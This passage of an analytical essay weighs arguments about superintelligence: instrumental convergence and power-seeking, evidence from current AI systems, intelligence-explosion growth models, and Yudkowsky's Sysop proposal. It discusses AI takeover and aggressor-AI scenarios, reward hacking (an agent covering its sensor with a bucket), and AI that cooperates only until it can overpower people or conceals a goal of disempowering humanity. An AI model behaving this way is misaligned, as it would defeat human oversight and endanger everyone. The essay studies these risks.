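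This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it assumes that training works, which the defenders of convergence doubt. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, claims that current methods can leave an AI with any of an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. On this view, we know so little about the goals that we may as well reason as if they were random. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad wants a strong argument before he accepts a strong conclusion. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, remarks that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Someone considering a commitment that nobody can undo should probably side with Tarsney, since they would have to live with the result either way.

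Tarsney also examines how much of the convergence thesis is true. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes with chosen probabilities. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even run some risk to get it. Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates survival as a common goal, against Gallow, though he has to assume that an agent that stays alive can still get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing.

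Few real choices are as neat as that, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, Veto, the agent rules out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In another, Boost, it picks one outcome to have a 25 per cent chance, and the rest have about 8 per cent each. An agent that would be happy with anything except a single disaster prefers Veto, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers Boost, because that outcome then has a 25 per cent chance instead of the 11 per cent it would have in Veto. Neither position is more powerful for every agent, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose if we don't know what it wants.

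Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes is at least as well off as it could be in any other position, whatever its goals. Something close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. So Tarsney expects convergence to predict the most when an agent has a good chance of dominating everyone, and perhaps very little in a crowded world where no agent can do that and trying is dangerous. This is awkward for anyone who wants a Sysop, since that position is about as close to absolute power as anyone has proposed. If people planned to create one, almost any capable agent that might get the post would have a reason to want it.

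One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they will accept whatever any one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Evidence from existing systems

We can also look at how AI systems behave now, though it's hard to know what to conclude. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its goal had seemed right until its surroundings changed. Another agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad discusses both cases and thinks we can't learn much from such simple agents about systems trained on vast amounts of human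 writing.

He reports a small test of his own on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he admits was far from the best. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as the machine does in a well-known example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

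The answer suggests that a language model can identify what's wrong with the plan, as the agent with the bucket presumably could not. But it comes from one conversation about an imaginary case, and a model's answers in a chat may differ from what a system does when it has tools, a long task and a reward for finishing. Thorstad himself points out that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would hardly tell us.

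Bostrom gave a deeper reason for caution in 2012. If an agent cooperates only because cooperation currently serves its goal best, it will stop as soon as it can do better without us. No system tested so far could have overpowered everybody, so good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence about a system that could. Bad behaviour in tests is also weak evidence, since a superintelligence would understand its instructions far better than the agent in the tomato garden did. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear whether it will be hard to reliably remove unwanted tendencies from AI agents.

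### What competition would do

When several powers compete, knowing what each one wants isn't enough to predict the outcome. But economists often predict how large numbers of people will behave without knowing their individual aims. Hanson applied their methods to the aftermath of a singularity in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He supposes that engineers learn to copy particular human brains into software before anyone builds a comparable AI by other means, and he calls the copies ems, short for emulations. He asks what standard economics and other social sciences imply about a world where skilled workers can copy themselves.

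Wages are the clearest example of what theory can predict. Suppose running an em (a brain emulation) as an engineer costs two dollars an hour, and companies pay engineers fifty. Anyone who copies a willing engineer makes a profit of forty-eight dollars an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage is close to two dollars. Hanson concludes that most ems would earn roughly what it costs to run them. He also concludes that the economy would grow far faster than ours and that humans with investments could live well on them.

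AI companies are building systems that aren't copies of anyone's brain, so the book's premise looks less likely than it did in 2016. The argument about wages still largely holds, because it requires only good workers who are cheap to copy, and that describes AI software at least as well as ems. But Hanson's more detailed forecasts about how ems would live depend on their having human minds, so we can't apply them to other kinds of AI.

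The more serious objection is that the forecast holds only if nobody interferes. A singleton could ban copying, or tax it until the wage stayed at fifty dollars. Yudkowsky's living allowance for new citizens would also make copies more expensive. Hanson's method is therefore best at describing what would happen if nobody designed anything. That description is useful because a designer has to compare any proposal with doing nothing, but it doesn't show whether a competitive world would last.

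Economics also gives a mildly encouraging reason to think that superintelligences might trade with us. Sandberg pointed out in 1998 that, by the law of comparative advantage, even a very advanced group can gain from trading with a backward one. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can produce one design or ten meals. If they trade one design for five meals, the AI gets five meals in the time it would have taken to make one, and the person gets a design in half the time it would have taken to make it. But the law compares trading with not trading, and a much stronger party may also be able to take the weaker party's land and use it for something else.

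Nielsen thought that superintelligences might not compete with us at all, just as humans and bacteria can both be considered dominant on Earth. He noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president, as an example of great intelligence without political ambition. Bostrom, however, argued that agents with different goals would converge on seeking resources. With good enough technology, almost any matter or energy can serve almost any goal, so it would be harder to find a niche that nobody else wants. But Bostrom also admitted that rivals complicate convergence in ways that nobody fully understands. For example, an agent that arrives after others have claimed everything within reach may have no reason to send out colonists. Economic reasoning works best in a world with many powers, while convergence works best when one agent could dominate the rest, so deciding which to rely on requires knowing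 how many powers there will be, which neither theory can predict.

### The values of whoever gets there first

In 1998 Bostrom suggested another way to predict the outcome if a single superintelligence becomes dominant. Its technology would let it make the world fit its values, and its creators could choose those values. He therefore proposed asking what the most influential people are likely to want around the time somebody builds it. For each plausible answer, there is an end state that contains as much as possible of what those people value. Once history started moving towards one of these end states, it would continue until it got there. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis.

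The hypothesis assumes that one superintelligence wins, that its creators give it the values they intend, and that it keeps them. Bostrom knew that a serious mistake could produce values nobody intended, and in his 2012 paper he makes this kind of prediction conditional on the creators' competence. He also mentions inheritance as another basis for prediction. A superintelligence that began as an emulation of a human brain might keep that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.

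*If Anyone Builds It* maintains that researchers can't reliably shape an AI's final goals. If that is right, the hypothesis loses most of its practical use. Suppose three groups have a 50, 30 and 20 per cent chance of building the first superintelligence, and each has a 60 per cent chance of giving it the intended values. The leading group's values then have a 30 per cent chance of shaping the future, and the other two groups' values have 18 and 12 per cent chances. The most likely outcome, at 40 per cent, is that values nobody chose shape the future, and even a detailed study of the groups' politics would not help predict what those values would be.

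A defender could answer that the world would still end up on some track, even if we couldn't tell beforehand which one. That seems right, and it's a reason to care a great deal about how competent the first builders are. But the hypothesis also lets us predict more about the outcome for some values than for others. We can roughly describe a universe full of park benches, but a ban on coercion leaves most of life under a Sysop undetermined.

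### What a designer still doesn't know

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to face problems that include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings with moral claims of their own. A designer would need to know something about all of these, and some of what they need to know may change along the way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most where it can advance through reasoning and simulation, as in computer science, and less where it needs slow or expensive experiments. Attackers might therefore gain an advantage in software years before anything changes for physical weapons, or the other way round.

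| What a designer needs to know | Physical limits | Convergent goals | Competition | Track hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether attack beats defence | Rules out some weapons and some warnings, but leaves the balance open | Gives agents reasons to do both, but doesn't say who would win | Helps to predict how rivals respond once they know the balance | Takes for granted that nobody can defeat the first superintelligence |
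| How many powers there will be | Open, though a single power would need trustworthy local copies | Open, though the forecast is strongest if one agent could dominate | Assumes several | Assumes one |
| Whether goals stay stable | Open, though distance makes a change slow to detect | Probably, if agents choose by their current goals, with exceptions for bargaining | Open; agents might change their goals to win trust | Assumes that they do |
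| What beings exist | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Huge numbers of copies, if copying is cheap and nobody restricts it | Whatever the winner's values favour |
| What those beings want | Nothing | Perhaps resources and other useful means, but not their final goals | Enough to estimate wages, but not their private aims | For the winner, its creators' values, if they make no serious mistake |

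## How far the intelligence explosion itself can be forecast

A good forecast of the takeoff would help a designer guess how many powers there will be, because a small lead matters more the faster AI improves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that if AI systems speed up AI research, the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind will widen, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. A slow takeoff would give rivals time to catch up.

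Speed also determines how long people have to correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Covid pandemic, when American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. If AI made a year's progress in a month, a committee on AI safety that took that long to meet would be discussing a system that its makers had already replaced.

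People disagree widely about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes two of the boldest statements. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that self-improvement would reach superintelligence in weeks or less once it passed a critical point. Economists who study the question aren't sure that progress would accelerate at all.

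### A model of the feedback loop

Most recent work starts from a simplified world in which AI systems do all the AI research and the stock of computer chips is fixed. The quality of AI software, S, is measured by how much research the chips can do with it. Doubling S is like doubling the number of researchers, which by itself would double the growth rate of S. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so doubling S also divides its growth rate by 2<sup>b</sup>, where b measures how fast improvements get harder to find. Together, these effects make the growth rate of S proportional to S<sup>1−b</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>b−1</sup> times as long as the last.

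Ten doublings make the software roughly a thousand times better. If b is 0.8, each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before, and all ten take about 5.8 times as long as the first. If b is 1.25, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and all ten take about 24.6 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take just under three years when b is 0.8 and just over twelve years when b is 1.25. The tenth doubling alone takes less than two months when b is 0.8 and more than two years when b is 1.25.

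Now add a rival company that follows the same path six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as good as the rival's. When it completes its tenth, its software is eight times as good if b is 0.8, but only about 15 per cent better if b is 1.25. So the same six-month lead could make one company dominant or hardly matter. (A rival with eight times as many chips could still make up the difference.)

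### What the data imply

Researchers estimate b by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They usually report r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, r is 1/b. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one.

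*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates from several fields and adds a new one. The last two columns of this table show the simple model's results for each estimate, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Reported range | Implied b | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 | 7.7 years |
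| Efficiency of running AI systems (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 | 3.1 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 | 2.1 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 | 1.3 years |

The central estimates look fairly close together, but the ranges are very wide. Ten doublings would take thirteen months at one end of Tadepalli's range and more than a thousand years at the other.

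The figure of 4.5 months comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It is an estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to halve the computing needed to train a system of a given ability. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research and r stayed at its central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

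That calculation relies on historical data in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. This is surprising, because one would expect some of the extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. A few months' difference hardly affects the conclusion, but the historical data may also give the wrong value for r. Computing power grew along with research effort throughout the period, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips.

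*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how that could matter. In the example, better software helps only up to the level of the computing power available for training. If computing power stayed at 100 units, raising software quality from 50 to 100 would double what the system can do, but raising it from 100 to a million would add nothing. Someone who had watched software and computing power grow together would see steady progress and have no warning that it was about to stop.

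### Many researchers or better ones

Treating software quality as a single number also implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli remarks that some number of first-year computer science students would then be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates *efficiency*, how much research AI systems get out of each chip, from *capability*, the share of research tasks they can do at all.

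An intelligence explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI systems quickly finish the tasks they can do and then wait for humans to finish the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips must handle more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of task an AI system completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Tadepalli assumes that a system can do every research task up to that length and none beyond it. Given how the lengths of METR's test tasks are distributed, each doubling of that length then automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only humans could do before. On this estimate, capability appears to grow more than fast enough. But a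 system that fails half the time hasn't automated a task, and METR's tests may not resemble the long, vague projects that would be the last left to automate.

A small change in the estimated growth of AI efficiency can change the forecast. According to Tadepalli's central estimates, AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. If efficiency had grown only 2.2-fold, the same calculation would predict that progress fades.

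Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the evidence, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. He says this is not the probability of an explosion. The ranges depend partly on judgment, and the model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments and training.

Those chips matter because AI researchers spend most of their computing power trying things out. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. Chan and colleagues think that an explosion driven by software alone is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better software wouldn't solve the problem, because it reduces the computing that each experiment needs but also makes the training runs effectively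 larger. However, researchers can already learn something about large systems from very small ones, and they may get better at it, though nobody knows whether this will outweigh the need for larger experiments.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff long before anyone had such data, most fully in a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improved itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world before anyone could respond. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, yet humans have been to the Moon. He concluded that modest improvements to a mind's design can make it enormously more capable.

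Hanson also expected a dramatic acceleration. Economic growth had sped up greatly with farming and again with industry, and he thought a third such change might make the world economy double in weeks or months. But he expected the gains to be spread across many organisations. He thought minds become capable mainly by accumulating a huge amount of useful detail, and no single project could gather it faster than an economy of specialists who trade with and copy one another.

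The two men therefore disagreed about how quickly discoveries would spread, as well as how quickly they would come. The growth model leaves out the spread of discoveries, but it's easy to add. Suppose the rival in the earlier example can copy each of the leader's advances within a month. Even with b at 0.8, the leader would then be only about 50 per cent ahead at its tenth doubling, instead of eight times as good. So Yudkowsky could be right about the acceleration and Hanson about the number of powers.

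So far, events have mostly supported Hanson's view. AI has advanced through vast data, computing power and engineering, and several companies are close to the front. A May 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that freely available models trailed the best private ones by about four months. But the debate was about what happens once AI does most of the research, and companies may not let their discoveries spread so freely then. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders might not notice how much research had been automated.

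### Is the loop already running?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. By August 2026, AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year.

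These are large changes, but neither percentage measures speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Outsiders also can't check the figure properly. Anthropic sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals.

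Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They assume that software progress has roughly kept pace with research effort (r = 1), and they use an estimate of how much the index rises as computing power grows. On these assumptions, progress accelerates without extra chips or staff if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

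They then estimate how much productivity has risen with each point so far. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. To reach it, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

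Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the gain over the same 16 points were twofold, each point would have been worth only about 4 per cent. Each step in this estimate is rough, but all the survey figures fall well below what a self-sustaining loop would need.

This is decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over those sixteen points, but it isn't evidence about the latest point. A point gained when AI can run whole experiments may be worth much more than one gained when it could only complete a line of code, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers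 find them increasingly useful. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Waiting for experiments

Greater intelligence can help a researcher choose better ideas to test, but no amount of it would remove the wait for results. Luuk, who works in research and development at the drug company Pfizer, examines this limit in a paper that models an investigator who picks the best available idea with some probability and otherwise picks at random.

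Suppose one idea in twenty works, and an investigator who fails to spot the best idea picks one at random. An ordinary investigator who spots the best idea 10 per cent of the time will choose a working idea in about 14.5 per cent of tests. A superintelligent one who spots it 90 per cent of the time will do so in about 90.5 per cent, and so make progress roughly six times as fast. If half of all ideas work, it is less than twice as fast. In this example the advantage can never exceed ninefold, the ratio of 90 to 10, however few ideas work. And if each test takes a month, even a perfect investigator makes only one discovery a month.

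Luuk's simulations stay within this ceiling, but they share the assumption that produces it. If the ordinary investigator spotted the best idea only 1 per cent of the time, the ceiling would be ninety. Likewise, a perfect investigator takes about 95 times as long in Luuk's simulated physical world as in his digital one, mainly because he assumed that physical tests take 100 times as long. His model also doesn't let intelligence make a test quicker, which a superintelligence might be good at. So although Luuk is surely right that choosing the right drug to test doesn't make the patients respond sooner, we can't learn from his simulations how large the delays would be.

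The limit applies more to what a superintelligence could do in the physical world than to how it would come about. Luuk accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error, and writing AI software is digital work. But Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs take three months or more, although companies can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one.

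Ord shows how much such delays affect the mathematics. In the simple model with b at 0.8, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes six months, the software becomes infinitely good less than a year after the tenth. Nobody believes this would really happen, and the result depends on improvements feeding back continuously. Ord instead counts whole trips round the loop, in which one AI system helps to build the next. He proves that if every trip takes at least some fixed minimum time, AI ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain on each trip.

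A slow loop could still produce extremely fast growth. Suppose each trip around the loop takes three months and adds the square of the system's current ability. Starting from 1, its ability would reach 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. People would have only four new systems to examine, and the last would be 43 times as capable as the one before. Ord worries that large jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A slow loop may therefore help a designer less than it seems to, because the number of chances to catch a mistake depends on how many intermediate systems people see.

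### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts of when an intelligence explosion would happen have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody built one. Vinge's forecast is still open only because its range was twenty-five years wide. Yudkowsky once worked towards a singularity in 2005, which was as much a target as a prediction, though he clearly thought it was achievable.

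Recent forecasts are more detailed, so people can check them sooner. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI systems automating AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was roughly two-thirds as fast as the scenario had predicted. If that continued, the events of late 2027 would move to about 2029. An error of a year or two would be much smaller than Good's, but the early part of the scenario was the easiest to predict, and the later part, in which AI research speeds itself up, hasn't been tested yet.

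Large surveys of AI researchers have tended to put human-level AI around the middle of the century or later, about twenty years or more after the date in *AI 2027*. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since AI could automate AI research well before it could do every other job.

Forecasts about AI research itself also differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which participants forecast the growth of effective computing power, which increases with more chips and better software. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with good records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts don't strictly conflict, because a system might build its successor no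 faster than people would have. But someone who believed Clark would be much more worried about running out of time.

Even a small disagreement about the trend can move a forecast date by years. The length of task that AI can manage has to double about six times to get from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take three months. METR's measurements have doubled roughly every seven months over their full history and, by one reading, every three months since 2024. Six doublings take a year and a half at the faster rate and three and a half years at the slower one.

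We can't learn much from these misses about how fast a takeoff would be once it began. Good was wrong about the century, but he could still be right that the first ultraintelligent machine will quickly design a better one. Nobody has a record of predicting the speed of intelligence explosions, because none has happened. A designer can partly avoid the problem of dates by tying a rule to an event, such as AI doing most AI research, instead of to a year. That doesn't work for speed, because the designer still has to decide how much time the rule should allow for people to act.

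### Which doubts will shrink

Some of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion should shrink before one could happen. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. No explosions occurred in the fifth of his runs with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of runs in the fastest fifth had one. Existing estimates of this rate differ about tenfold, so better measurements could help a lot.

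AI companies hold most of the data that would settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI systems. A company could also give randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra computing power and see which helps more. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers or twice the chips. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular reports, partly because companies currently disclose only what they choose to.

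But Tadepalli's 45 per cent is a share of the uncertainty inside his model, and measuring efficiency more precisely won't show whether the model is right. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models on industries whose technology improved by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion might involve the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and we can't check how well that many would work together until they exist. Because computers have physical limits, r must eventually fall below one, but we don't know whether that would happen after three doublings or thirty.

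It may be just as hard to tell beforehand which parts of the work AI will fail to speed up. Suppose that preparing data and running the training each account for half the cost of a new system, and that AI makes only the training cheaper. Costs will fall quickly at first, but they can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and while it is happening it might look just like the start of an explosion. They also think AI could become far better at improving its own algorithms without improving nearly as much at other work, in which case an explosion within AI labs might not speed up growth in most of the economy.

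The opposite mistake is also possible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes six months, the first three take about sixteen months when b is 0.8 and eighteen months when b is 1, the value at which progress never accelerates. This two-month difference would be very hard to measure while companies were also buying more chips. After three doublings the software would be eight times as good as at the start, and with b at 0.8 the next seven doublings would take only another nineteen months.

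## The argument for a Sysop, premise by premise

A designer who can't predict how a takeoff will go, or whether attackers will have the advantage afterwards, could look for an arrangement that would be best in every case. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a Sysop was such an arrangement. He didn't claim to know who would win a war between superintelligences, but he expected a world without a Sysop to go badly whoever won.

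### If attack wins, and if defence wins

Yudkowsky started from Egan's *Diaspora* and complained that it never explains why everyone has become peaceful. Most people might stop fighting once they are free, immortal and rich, but it takes only one aggressor to start a war. During the twentieth century weapons improved much faster than defences, and no shield we have would survive a direct hit by a nuclear bomb. He didn't know whether attack would keep its advantage at the limits of technology.

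Suppose it does. New superhuman AIs keep appearing, and each becomes the operating system of its own polis. Most are benevolent, and a few are cruel but keep to themselves. Eventually one appears that is both cruel and aggressive, and it takes over everybody whom an existing superintelligence isn't defending. If attack beats defence, those defences won't hold for long either. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up.

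If defence wins, nobody has to fear conquest, but Yudkowsky thought this could be even worse. The rulers of a polis could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to help.

A Sysop would prevent both disasters. Polises could still exist on top of it, but it would step in if one of them attacked a neighbour or tortured a resident. It would also unobtrusively watch Earth, in case somebody built an AI on a home computer to torment it.

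This kind of reasoning is convenient when you know little about the future. If one option is better than another in every possible case, you can choose it without knowing how likely each case is. But Yudkowsky's two cases don't cover every possibility. Suppose a polis can hold out against any attacker with less than ten times its strength. Among a hundred equally strong polises, no single polis could conquer another, but any ten together could break into an eleventh that tortured its residents. The ten would have to find out about the torture and agree to act, and ten cruel polises could also join forces against a kind one, but neither of Yudkowsky's disasters would be inevitable.

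The argument also depends on timing. If defence beats attack, a polis that finishes its defences before the Sysop arrives will be safe from the Sysop too. Yudkowsky assumed a very fast takeoff when he described the likely order of events. The Transition Guide would develop nanotechnology by the quickest route, turn itself into a Sysop or build one, and sweep Earth with microscopic machines. In a slow takeoff, several other AIs might have finished their defences by then. So although Yudkowsky did not have to forecast whether attack or defence would win, he still had to forecast how fast the takeoff would be.

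### The chance of an aggressor

Someone who turns over enough cards is certain to find the ace of spades because the deck contains one, but we don't know whether future AIs will include an aggressor. If there are 100 independent AIs, each with a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none is an aggressor is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore about 63 per cent.

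If the other AIs can contain 90 per cent of aggressors, each AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one that nobody can stop. The chance that at least one such AI appears is 9.5 per cent. With 1,000 AIs it climbs back to 63 per cent, so containment only delays such an AI if new AIs keep coming at the same risk. But the risk may fall. If each new AI were half as likely to be an aggressor as the one before, perhaps because the existing AIs helped to build it, the total risk would never reach 2 per cent, however many AIs there were.

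A Sysop does better on this measure only if its own chance of failure is lower. It could easily beat 63 per cent, but to beat 9.5 per cent it would have to be more than 90.5 per cent reliable. Yudkowsky's best point here is that a Sysop is a single AI, so the risk is taken only once. If programmers can build AIs that each have a 1 per cent chance of being aggressors, the Sysop would presumably have a 1 per cent chance too.

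However, a Sysop can fail in more ways than an ordinary AI can. An AI that misunderstands coercion does limited harm if it runs one polis, whose residents may be able to leave, but a Sysop would impose the same misunderstanding everywhere. If a Sysop had a 1 per cent chance of being malevolent and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of making some other disastrous mistake, its chance of failing would be about 11 per cent. That is slightly worse than the result for the hundred AIs that can contain most aggressors.

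In a March 2000 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky imagined a thousand people who all wanted to become superintelligent. If they fought, each would have a 0.1 per cent chance of winning, whereas a Sysop they all trusted might have a 30 per cent chance of working. He concluded that refusing the Sysop meant sacrificing yourself and your planet to an instinct.

The comparison assumes that they would certainly fight. If they might not, a 30 per cent chance is unimpressive. The hundred AIs, each with a 1 per cent risk of becoming an aggressor, have a 37 per cent chance of producing none, even with no means of containing anyone. Yudkowsky no doubt meant his 30 per cent as an illustration, but the argument depends heavily on how reliable the guardian is.

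### How bad each failure would be

The calculation so far has treated all disasters as equally bad. To compare them, suppose that each AI has a 1 per cent chance of being malevolent, and that a malevolent AI destroys everyone else if it can and otherwise tortures its own residents. Suppose also that all polises are the same size.

| Arrangement | If attack wins, chance that everyone is lost | If defence wins, chance that everyone lives under a torturer | If defence wins, expected share of people who do |
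|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent AIs | 63% | Practically zero | 1% |
| 100 AIs that can contain 90% of aggressors | 9.5% | Practically zero | 1% |
| A Sysop with a 1% chance of malevolence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A Sysop with a 10% chance of malevolence | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If attack wins, the Sysop with a 1 per cent risk is clearly the safest arrangement. If defence wins, it is no safer than the polises. There will probably be a torturer somewhere among the hundred polises, but on average only 1 per cent of people will live under one, and the expected share is the same under the Sysop. The difference is that under the Sysop either nobody suffers or everybody does. (A torturer might create trillions of extra victims, but a malevolent Sysop would have a hundred times as much computing power for doing the same.)

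Someone who especially fears losing everything would therefore prefer the polises if defence is stronger than attack, unless the Sysop were more reliable than an ordinary polis. It might be, if the most careful programmers succeeded first. But how reliable the Sysop has to be then depends on the balance between attack and defence, which was supposed not to matter.

### Flaws in common

The calculation also treats the AIs as independent, which they may not be. If a hundred AIs all descend from one company's design, they may share a flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them are aggressors and a 99 per cent chance that none is. The chance of at least one aggressor is then 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent, so a Sysop built from the same design would be no safer. But if the flaw does exist, there will be no benevolent AI to contain the aggressors.

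Most cases would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes every AI an aggressor, and each AI also has a separate 0.5 per cent chance of being one. The chance of at least one aggressor among a hundred AIs is then about 40 per cent. If the AIs can contain 90 per cent of the aggressors that arise separately, the chance of disaster falls to about 5 per cent. A common design therefore weakens Yudkowsky's case for a single guardian, since many similar AIs are less likely to include an aggressor than many AIs with different designs. It also weakens the popular objection that a Sysop puts all our eggs in one basket, since AIs with the same design can all fail in the same way.

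A Sysop would face this problem internally, because it would need local copies spread across great distances. A critic on the Extropians list asked what the other copies would do if they disapproved of one copy's decision. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect the copies to disagree about goals any more than he expected them to discover different laws of arithmetic. If he was right, the copies would never fight, but none of them would catch an error in their shared goals.

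Separate AIs might catch such an error. In a May 2004 discussion on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, Yudkowsky said he saw no benefit in having several AIs, except as a way to avoid the hard part of the problem. Mark Waser replied that a benevolent AI might change its goals in a way that passes every test but proves catastrophic when circumstances change. Three other benevolent AIs working closely with it, he argued, might notice the danger first.

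Having three AIs check one another works only if they think differently. If each has a 10 per cent chance of missing an error, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if they err independently, but one time in ten if they reason identically, which is no better than a single AI. But AIs that differ enough to catch one another's mistakes may also differ enough to come into conflict, which is the danger a Sysop was meant to remove. Nobody has shown how much difference would let them catch mistakes without causing conflict.

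### Keeping the peace without a Sysop

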